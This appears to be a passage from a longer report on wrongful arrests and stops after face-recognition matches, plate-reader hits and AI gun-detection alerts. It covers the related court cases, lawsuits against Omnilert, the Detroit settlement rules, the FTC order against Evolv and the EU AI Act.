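In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) imitated the fraud checks at the Australian passport office. Participants saw a real passport photograph above eight candidates that face recognition software had picked from more than a million passports. They had 18 seconds per list to select the same person or answer that the person was not there. Half of the lists included an older photograph of the right person.

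| Group | Number tested | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who review such lists in their daily work | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Someone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50 per cent, slightly more than the passport officers, without finding anybody. The officers' individual scores ranged from 20 to 85 per cent, and years in the job made no measurable difference. The specialists missed as many matches as the others but less often chose the wrong person, the error that can put an innocent person in jail. Only seven specialists took part, and the study cannot show whether training or natural ability explains the result.

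The software made the task harder by picking, from a million faces, the eight that most resembled the applicant, so participants saw almost no easy cases. Reviewers of gun alerts have the same difficulty.

Real searches differ from the experiment in several ways. The right person appeared in half of the experiment's lists, but White and colleagues point out that this happens far less often in real fraud checks, and people tend to miss rare targets. The stored photographs were several years old, which made matches harder to recognise. Participants saw the candidates in random order, whereas police may see them ranked. A ranking could help if a good algorithm has put the right person first, but it could also persuade a reviewer to accept an innocent person at the top.

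Grother thinks current algorithms are far better than people at comparing strangers' faces, but that people can still be better at ruling somebody out, for example by spotting a small feature that appears in only one picture. A person can also consider the rest of the case. Where the suspect was at the time of the crime is often much better evidence than another look at the same two faces.

### Wrongful arrests after a face search

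Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. A face-recognition search using a dim still from the shop's video had ranked his old driving-licence photograph ninth among the possible matches. Detectives then put his picture in a photo line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video. They did not establish where Williams had been on the day of the theft. The city later settled his lawsuit and changed its rules.

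The line-up mostly repeated the software's match and added little independent evidence. The software finds a face that resembles the one in the video, and police place it among others that were not chosen for such a close resemblance. A witness who picks the best likeness will therefore tend to pick the suspect, even if the suspect is innocent.

Detroit police made a similar mistake in February 2023, when they arrested Porcha Woodruff over a robbery and carjacking. A face recognition search had returned her mugshot from 2015, and the victim picked her from a line-up that used the same picture. Woodruff was eight months pregnant, but nothing in the victim's account suggested that the woman involved was. Detectives could have noticed the mismatch by comparing the account with a recent photograph or by meeting Woodruff before they sought a warrant.

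In February 2025, a man exposed himself to a woman in New York. Police used face recognition software, which returned several possible matches, including Trevis Williams, and the woman identified him in a photo line-up. Williams was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described, and his phone's location data placed him miles from the scene. Police arrested him in April without checking that data, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

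In April and May 2025, somebody used a fake US Army identity card to take thousands of dollars from banks in North Dakota. FOX 29's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case* reports that, according to charging documents, police in Fargo used face recognition to identify the woman in the surveillance video as Angela Lipps. Lipps lived in Tennessee and says she had never been to North Dakota or on an aeroplane. Her case became widely known in 2026.

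Police arrested her in July 2025, and she spent almost four months in a Tennessee jail before her transfer to North Dakota, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma Jailed* (2026). Reason reports that she spent nearly six months in jail in total, while A&E Crime + Investigation reports five. Bank transactions showed that she was in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. She says the police released her after a five-minute conversation about those records, which they could have requested before arresting her.

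Fargo's police at first said they had used the right safeguards. A week later, their chief apologised for mistakes in the case, according to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). He had discovered that the match came from a neighbouring department's software rather than the state's database. An investigator who does not know which software produced a match cannot know how many photos it searched or what similarity score it required, and so has little idea how reliable the match is.

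ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* lists these cases with others from Nevada, Florida and Arizona. The organisation says that supporters of the technology called Robert Williams's arrest an isolated mistake, and argues that the later cases disprove this. The later cases show that the mistake recurs, but not how often, because nobody has counted the searches that US police make or the innocent people who never learned that a face search led to their arrest.

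### The police case for face recognition

British police make around 25,000 searches of the Police National Database each month, according to the Home Office. It argues that the searches help police identify suspects faster and more accurately, and that they can identify missing or dead people when other methods would not work. It also insists that officers treat a match as intelligence, not evidence, and look for other evidence before they act. Each of the four American arrests would have been unlikely if the detectives had followed that rule. But the Home Office does not say how many of the searches identify the right person, or how often officers investigate the wrong one.

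Better counts exist for live face recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watch list. London's Metropolitan Police reported 962 arrests from its deployments in the year to September 2025, and ten false alerts among more than three million faces. Assuming an average watch list of 10,000 names, that would be about one false alert per three billion comparisons, a rate thousands of times lower than the one per million in the earlier arithmetic. Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people, which is too few cases to measure a difference precisely but enough to justify a closer look.

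This strong result weakens any claim that face recognition is too inaccurate for police to use at all, but it does not apply to the detectives' searches in Detroit or Fargo. The London cameras film people at fairly close range, the software applies a strict threshold, and an officer can ask the person for identification on the spot. A detective working from an old, blurred image has none of these advantages.

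### Number plates

Three different errors can lead to a wrongful stop when a number-plate reader checks a plate against its "hot list" of stolen or wanted vehicles.

| Error | Example | How an officer can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Misread character | The software reads a 7 as a 2 | Compare the actual plate with the alert |
| Match to the wrong record | Another state has issued the same characters | Compare the state, the make and the type of vehicle |
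| Stale record | The owner recovered the car months ago | Ask the agency that entered the record |

In Toledo, Ohio, in 2024, a plate reader confused a 7 with a 2 on Brandon Upchurch's plate and matched his truck to a wanted vehicle. Officers stopped the truck, and a police dog bit him. A 2 and a 7 look alike, as a phone and a pistol do, and dirt or glare can remove the few pixels that distinguish them. But an officer behind a truck is much closer to the plate than a camera is to a student's hand, so reading the plate aloud and comparing it with the alert should have prevented the stop. A misread plate also led to the stop at issue in the federal case *Green v. San Francisco*.

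In Aurora, Colorado, the software read the plate correctly. Police stopped Brittney Gilliam in August 2020 while she was out with four girls from her family, made the children lie face down in a car park and handcuffed some of them. The hot list included a stolen motorcycle from Montana with the same plate number as her Colorado car. Better character recognition would not have prevented the stop. The officers needed to notice that the stolen vehicle was a motorcycle from another state.

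Outdated records are harder for officers to spot at the roadside. In November 2018, sheriff's deputies in California held Brian Hofer, a privacy campaigner, at gunpoint because his rental car was on a list of stolen vehicles. Police had recovered the car before he rented it, but nobody had removed the record, which matched the car's plate, state and model.

Published measurements of misreads are scarce and can seem to contradict the accuracy that sellers advertise. Jason Potts, a police officer in Vallejo, California, reported in 2018 on a field trial in which 37 per cent of the hits from fixed readers were misreads. The error rate across all plates can be much lower. Suppose a camera reads 100,000 plates and misreads 3 per cent of them, and one misread in a hundred matches a plate on the hot list. That makes 30 false hits. If 50 of the vehicles are wanted, the camera reads about 48 of those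 correctly, so 30 of its 78 hits, or 38 per cent, are wrong. A reader with 97 per cent accuracy can therefore be wrong in more than a third of its hits because so few of the vehicles it sees are wanted. Most gun alerts are false for the same reason, since guns are rare in what the cameras record.

Police can check each plate-reader hit and still keep nearly all the benefit of the readers, because the check takes so little time. The alert could show the picture of the plate next to the characters on the hot list, with the state and a description of the wanted vehicle. Software could also mark a doubtful character as "2 or 7" instead of choosing one. To catch stale records, a dispatcher has to confirm the vehicle is still wanted before officers draw their guns, but this fails if the agency that entered the record has not updated its own files.

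## What police may do on an alert, and who answers for a mistake

The Fourth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, whether an officer acts on a witness's report or a computer's alert. Police need stronger grounds for a more intrusive search or seizure.

| What police do | What they generally need |
|---|---|
| Walk up to somebody and ask a question | Nothing, as long as the person is free to leave |
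| Stop somebody briefly | Reasonable suspicion of a crime |
| Pat somebody down for weapons | A lawful stop, and reasonable suspicion that the person is armed and dangerous |
| Arrest somebody | Probable cause |

The Detroit police manual attached to the *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024) defines reasonable suspicion as specific facts, with reasonable inferences from them, that would convince an ordinarily prudent person "that criminality is at hand". Probable cause is a stronger standard, requiring roughly a fair probability that the person has committed a crime. Courts don't attach percentages to either standard, but reasonable suspicion doesn't require that a crime be more likely than not.

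Even a correct gun alert may not show a crime. Carrying a gun at a school is usually illegal, but many states let adults carry one openly in the street. In *United States v. Black* (2013), the federal appeals court that covers Maryland held that openly carrying a gun where that is legal does not by itself justify a stop.

### Green v. City and County of San Francisco

The closest precedent for acting on a faulty alert is *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (Sessions, 2014), in which the federal appeals court for the western states considered a number-plate reader's error. On the night of 30 March 2009, the reader on a San Francisco police car misread Denise Green's plate, 5SOW350, as 5SOW750.

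1. The photograph was too dark and blurred for the officers in the car to check. They had a suspect in custody and could not follow Green, so they radioed the number and described a dark Lexus.
2. The dispatcher confirmed that police wanted 5SOW750, but that plate belonged to a grey GMC truck.
3. Sergeant Ja Han Kim, who had heard this, saw Green's Lexus and noticed that the first three characters matched. He followed her and stopped behind her at a red light, but never read the whole plate.
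4. At least four officers then stopped Green and pointed guns at her, including a shotgun. Kim handcuffed her on her knees.
5. The officers searched Green and her car before Kim finally checked her full plate number and found that nobody had reported the car stolen.

Green said the stop lasted up to 20 minutes, while the police said it was much shorter. A lower court ruled for the police without a trial. The appeals court reversed that decision because a jury could find that Kim had no reasonable suspicion, that the stop amounted to an arrest without probable cause, and that the officers used excessive force. It did not find that the police had violated Green's rights, and it refused to let her win without a trial.

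The court said that an unconfirmed plate-reader hit does not, alone, create reasonable suspicion. San Francisco had not disputed that point, so it may not amount to a general rule for machine alerts. The city trained its officers to check the plate by eye and then confirm that police still wanted the vehicle. The parties disputed whether Kim could assume that the other officers had checked the plate by eye, although they had never told him so.

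The court was stricter about drawn guns and handcuffs, which will ordinarily violate the Fourth Amendment if police have only reasonable suspicion. It listed four circumstances that may justify them:

- the suspect resists, or does something that suggests danger or flight
- police have information that the suspect is currently armed
- the stop closely follows a violent crime
- police have information that a violent crime may be about to happen.

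None of these circumstances applied to Green, but a gun alert appears to supply the second. The same alert can then be the reason officers both stop a person and draw their guns, so its reliability matters a great deal.

### How reliable an alert has to be

In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller told police that a young man in a plaid shirt at a bus stop was carrying a gun. Officers searched him and found one. The Supreme Court unanimously held the search unlawful because nothing showed that the caller was reliable. The Court refused to make an exception for reports of guns, but it left open whether officials in places such as schools and airports could make protective searches on weaker information.

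A gun alert is better evidence than that call in one respect, because it comes with a picture that an officer can examine. Unlike the anonymous caller, the system also has a track record, but in Baltimore County that record makes its alerts less credible. Fewer than 1 per cent of the alerts there required a call to the police, and *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026), from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, alleges that school officials knew the system regularly produced false alerts.

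In the earlier example, 64 per cent of the alerts that human reviewers confirmed were real, compared with about one in 190 of those they cancelled. A court would probably accept an alert confirmed with that accuracy as grounds for a stop. A stop would be much harder to defend if officers knew that reviewers had cancelled the alert.

The vendor's confirmation may not be enough by itself. Omnilert's monitoring staff had already filtered the Baltimore County alerts, yet those alerts very rarely needed the police. A confirmation from the district's reviewers should therefore count for much more than one from Omnilert.

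Officers on the way to a school usually know only what the dispatcher tells them. *Green* allows an officer to rely on a colleague's information if doing so is reasonable. Under *United States v. Hensley* (1985), however, a stop based on another officer's bulletin is unlawful if whoever issued the bulletin lacked reasonable suspicion, although the officer who made the stop may have a good-faith defence. At Kenwood, a police sergeant had helped cancel the alert, but the officers who responded apparently did not know that. Courts disagree on how far to combine the knowledge of officers who have not shared it with each other.

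The other three students raise a separate problem because the software had flagged only the object in Taki Allen's hand. In *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979), the Supreme Court held that being near a suspect is not enough to justify searching somebody, although officers can argue that they had to control everyone near a suspected gun. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert Litigation* takes the Court's position on gun alerts, and argues that an AI alert alone should never justify a stop or search.

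### The case for an immediate response

A strict rule against acting on unverified alerts could be disastrous if a gun is real, because in a school shooting more people may die with every minute spent checking. Police in Uvalde, Texas, faced fierce criticism in 2022 for waiting more than an hour to confront a gunman. *Graham v. Connor* (1989) requires courts to judge force from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene, who may have to decide in a split second. In an emergency, police may also enter a building without a warrant.

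This is a good reason to send officers quickly, but a weaker reason for them to point guns at the first student they see. A dispatcher can send a car and check the alert's status while the car is on the way. Officers can also keep their guns lowered. *Green* treats this as an available alternative, and it roughly halved mistaken shootings in Taylor's simulation.

The argument is particularly weak for Kenwood. The school resource officer learned of the alert 11 minutes after the reviewers had cancelled it. Nobody had reported a shot or seen a gun in person. Asking whether the alert was still active would have taken less time than the drive.

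Police may fear a lawsuit if they respond too slowly, but that risk is probably smaller than it seems. In June 2026 the Texas Supreme Court dismissed an appeal by Uvalde survivors who had sued state and local police for negligence, according to KFBK News Radio's *Texas Supreme Court Tosses Uvalde Shooting Survivors' Lawsuit* (2026). The ruling left in place a decision that the state's law on suing public bodies did not cover the claims. It applies only to Texas, but the US Constitution does not generally require police to protect people from private violence either. An unjustified stop at gunpoint, however, can violate the Fourth Amendment. Officers are under real pressure to hurry, but that pressure is mainly moral and political rather than legal.

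### Allen v. Omnilert

The four Kenwood students sued Omnilert, the county, its school board, and individual school and police officials on 17 November 2026 in the Circuit Court for Baltimore County. They allege unreasonable search and seizure, false arrest, false imprisonment, negligence and gross negligence, among other claims, according to IBTimes UK. Their lawyer said in an interview carried by WSVN that it is also partly a products liability case.

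They want compensation and punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct. They also want the court to bar the county and its schools from using Omnilert, or any comparable system, until there are adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. Such an order could help other students more than the damages would, because it would also apply to a comparable replacement.

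Omnilert apologised for what the students went through and said it would respond to the complaint in court. In a statement to WMAR-2 News, it defended its product on the grounds that the district's staff cancelled the alert and everyone who had received it was notified. The school system and the police declined to discuss the suit with the station. A district official told TMZ that all the district's schools use Omnilert as part of a "multi-tiered approach" to safety (*Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up*).

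Each defendant can blame another. Omnilert will probably argue that its role ended when the alert was cancelled and that the principal's report caused the search. The students can answer that the company's own reviewers approved a picture of a chip bag and that its product let the principal open a cancelled alert. The district may argue that the principal departed from its procedure, under which the safety office decided whether to contact police. That defence depends on whether anyone had taught her the procedure, and the district could not produce attendance records for her training.

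The officers can say that they relied on a colleague's report of a gun. They may also claim qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages under federal civil rights law unless they violated a right that was clearly established at the time. The court in *Green* found that the right not to face such tactics without good reason was clearly established. A Maryland court does not have to follow that decision, and the officers can argue that their case differs because they had a report of a weapon. The county cannot claim qualified immunity, but under federal law the students would have to show that its policy or custom caused the violation. One bad decision by an officer usually isn't enough to show that.

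What the officers knew about Omnilert could therefore matter. Simpson (2026) reports in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* that, according to the complaint, one officer said after the searches, "It's the Omnilert." If officers knew beforehand that the report came from Omnilert and that its alerts were usually false, they had less reason to believe that Allen was armed. But this later remark does not establish what they knew when they drew their guns.

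The complaint also cites texts in which the principal and the school resource officer joked about the incident. The students may use these to argue for punitive damages. But the texts were sent after the search, so they are weak evidence of whether the principal knew the alert had been cancelled when she reported it.

### The Antioch suits

Antonyous Henin, who was injured in the Antioch shooting, sued Omnilert and the installer, System Integrations, in Davidson County Circuit Court on 1 May 2026. The lawyer Timothy Pastore describes the claims in Security Business' *Legal Brief* (2026).

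| Defendant | Allegation |
|---|---|
| Omnilert | The product's design was defective |
| Omnilert | The company failed to warn of known limits, such as camera placement, lighting and distance |
| Omnilert | Its marketing was negligently misleading and broke Tennessee's consumer protection law |
| System Integrations | It was negligent in installing, configuring and positioning the cameras |

Henin wants compensation, legal costs and triple damages under the consumer protection law. Pastore thinks the failure-to-warn claim may matter most, because Omnilert could lose on it even if the software worked exactly as designed. On that claim, the company's best-known defence would help Henin. Its chief executive told NBC News, according to Futurism, that the gun was not visible and that this was "not a case of the firearm not being recognized by the system". If so, Henin's lawyers can ask whether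 Omnilert had clearly told the district how much of a building its cameras might not cover.

The lawsuit contrasts the product's limits with Omnilert's marketing claim that visual gun detection "could have mitigated or prevented" the 2018 shooting at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Florida. The jury may never hear about the claims Omnilert allegedly removed from its website after the Antioch shooting. Pastore explains that courts generally do not allow later improvements as proof of liability, because companies might otherwise avoid making them.

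Henin must also show that a working detector would have protected him. He told NewsChannel 5 that the first shot injured him (*Antioch High shooting survivor sues AI gun detection companies*). An alert at the moment the gunman drew would have come too late, so this part of the case depends heavily on whether the gun was visible to a camera well before then. Neither company had responded to the station's request for comment.

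The parents of Josselin Corea Escalante, who died in the shooting, have sued the school district instead. According to Nashville Scene, they claim negligence partly because Omnilert's system failed to spot the gun. Their suit also cites the gunman's earlier violence and teachers' warnings, and buying a gun detector does not answer the charge that a school ignored a dangerous student.

Together, the Kenwood and Antioch suits give vendors reason to avoid both false alarms and misses. If only misses led to damages, a vendor could protect itself by forwarding every doubtful image. Liability for false alarms makes that more expensive. Neither suit has gone to trial yet.

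### Rules that require independent evidence

Detroit has some of the most detailed rules on acting on a machine's answer. They come from its 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongly arrested after a face search. The city agreed to pay him $300,000, as White (2024) reported in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, and to change its procedures:

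- Police may run a face search only for robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide or first-degree home invasion. A watch theft like the one in Williams's case would not qualify.
- Two examiners and a supervisor must approve a match before an investigator receives it as a lead.
- An investigator needs independent, reliable evidence against the person before holding a line-up.
- A match and a line-up identification together are still not enough for an arrest.

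The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) calls a line-up based only on a face match "rigged". The settlement also forbids police from using the matched photograph in the line-up or telling the witness about the match. Witnesses must see one photograph at a time and state how confident they are.

Extra approvals do not replace new evidence. In *It didn't make sense at all* (Michigan Public, 2024), Detroit police said they had adopted a policy with "three independent sign offs" after Williams's arrest. If that policy was in force by February 2023, it did not prevent Porcha Woodruff's arrest that month.

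Examiners must also use the forms that go with each search to record defects in the picture and how many other photographs of the matched person the database holds. If it holds six and the search returned only one, the match deserves more suspicion. Police must give the forms to prosecutors if anyone is charged, so defence lawyers may be able to obtain them. The police also had to audit their cases back to 2017 and notify prosecutors of any arrest or warrant without independent evidence. The federal court can enforce the agreement until June 2028.

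Some states have adopted narrower versions of the same idea. Since October 2024, Maryland has not allowed a face match to be the sole basis for probable cause. Under Virginia's plate-reader law, in force since July 2025, a hit is not by itself reasonable suspicion. Before a stop, an officer must confirm that the plate or vehicle matches the database record, or have a separate reason for suspicion. The law in effect requires the practice that San Francisco failed to follow in *Green*.

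Neither law applies to gun alerts. Detroit's rules could not simply be copied for them, because a detective can spend a week checking an alibi but officers responding to a possible gun have minutes. An equivalent rule would have to accept evidence officers can get quickly, such as a second camera angle or a phone call to a nearby teacher. If officers can safely observe the person first, what they see is also independent evidence.

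### Accuracy claims and the Evolv case

In November 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission took action against Evolv, a maker of entrance scanners, alleging that it had made false claims about how well its scanners detect weapons and ignore harmless items. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak dissented in part but supported the settlement as a way to stop deception in the market for school security (Holyoak, 2024, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*).

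The FTC submitted the proposed order to a federal court with its *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024). The order bans Evolv from making unsupported claims about its products. According to ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues Evolv over claims about its AI-powered security system*, this covers claims about detecting weapons, reducing false alarms and outperforming metal detectors. Evolv also had to let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023.

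Evolv said it was pleased that the agency "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology", PYMNTS reported in *FTC*. That fairly describes the limits of the case. The order concerns what Evolv tells customers and sets no minimum detection rate or maximum number of false alarms. A company can lawfully sell a poor detector if it describes it honestly.

The order binds only Evolv, but the general ban on deceptive advertising applies to other sellers of gun detectors too. A regulator could demand evidence for Omnilert's claim that its software distinguishes guns from phones and hand tools, or for ZeroEyes' claim that human checks "ensure no false alerts". Even if every seller complied, a buyer would learn only whether the advertised claims had support, and a seller that advertises no error rate would not have to measure one.

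### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) regulates some of these systems before they cause harm, with the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses. Providers of high-risk systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, state it in the instructions, and examine their training data for bias. They must also design these systems so that people can oversee them, with attention to automation bias.

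Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to separately verify a remote biometric identification, such as a match between a face on a street camera and a database, before anyone acts on it. But this check does not apply to police, border and asylum authorities where EU or national law deems it disproportionate. The exception may therefore remove the safeguard in the cases where a mistake leads to an arrest.

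Article 26 contains a rule closer to Detroit's. When police search recorded footage for a suspect's face, they may not rely on the software's output alone to make a decision that has adverse legal effects on the person.

A gun detector that identifies nobody falls outside the rules on biometric identification. It does not clearly fit the other entries on the Act's high-risk list either:

- The law enforcement entry covers tools such as lie detectors and assessments of whether someone will commit a crime, but does not mention finding objects on camera.
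- The education entry covers admissions, grading and the detection of cheating in tests, but not school security.
- The entry on essential services includes systems that dispatch emergency services or set their priority, and it names the police.

The last entry could apply to a detector that calls the police automatically or ranks alerts for a dispatcher, but probably not to one that only sends a picture to a reviewer. Two schools using the same neural network could therefore have different legal duties, depending on how they connect it to the police. A detector that protects a power station might also fall under another entry on the list, which covers safety components of critical infrastructure.

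Even systems on the list have until December 2027 to comply, because the EU has postponed the duties for these uses from August 2026. Data protection law already applies to footage of identifiable people, but it does not require a vendor to publish how often its detector mistakes a phone for a gun.

### Where the rules leave gaps

The rules cover either a system's accuracy or what people do with its output, and few of them apply to camera-based gun detectors.

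| Rule | Accuracy | Response | Gun alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment | Sets no standard, but an unreliable alert is weaker grounds for a stop | Limits stops, searches and force | Covered |
| Detroit settlement | Examiners record picture quality | Independent evidence before a line-up or arrest | Not covered |
| Virginia plate-reader law | An officer checks each hit | Verification or separate suspicion before a stop | Not covered |
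| FTC order | Evolv needs evidence for its claims | None | Not covered |
| AI Act, high-risk duties | Providers must declare accuracy | Two-person check for biometric identification | Probably covered only if the system dispatches police or protects critical infrastructure |

The Fourth Amendment is the only rule in the table that clearly applies to a gun alert in an American school, and courts usually enforce it after the stop. Its protection is also hard to predict, because no court in these cases has decided how often a gun detector must be right before police may rely on it. A jury might consider the rate of false alarms, but a district that does not record what each alert showed cannot give a reliable figure.

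Lawsuits can force a company or a district to disclose such records, though a private settlement may keep them from other buyers. Legislators could close the two largest gaps by requiring vendors to report false alarms and misses from cameras in use, and by extending Virginia's approach to gun alerts. None of the rules in the table expressly requires a police dispatcher to ask whether someone has already cancelled the alert.
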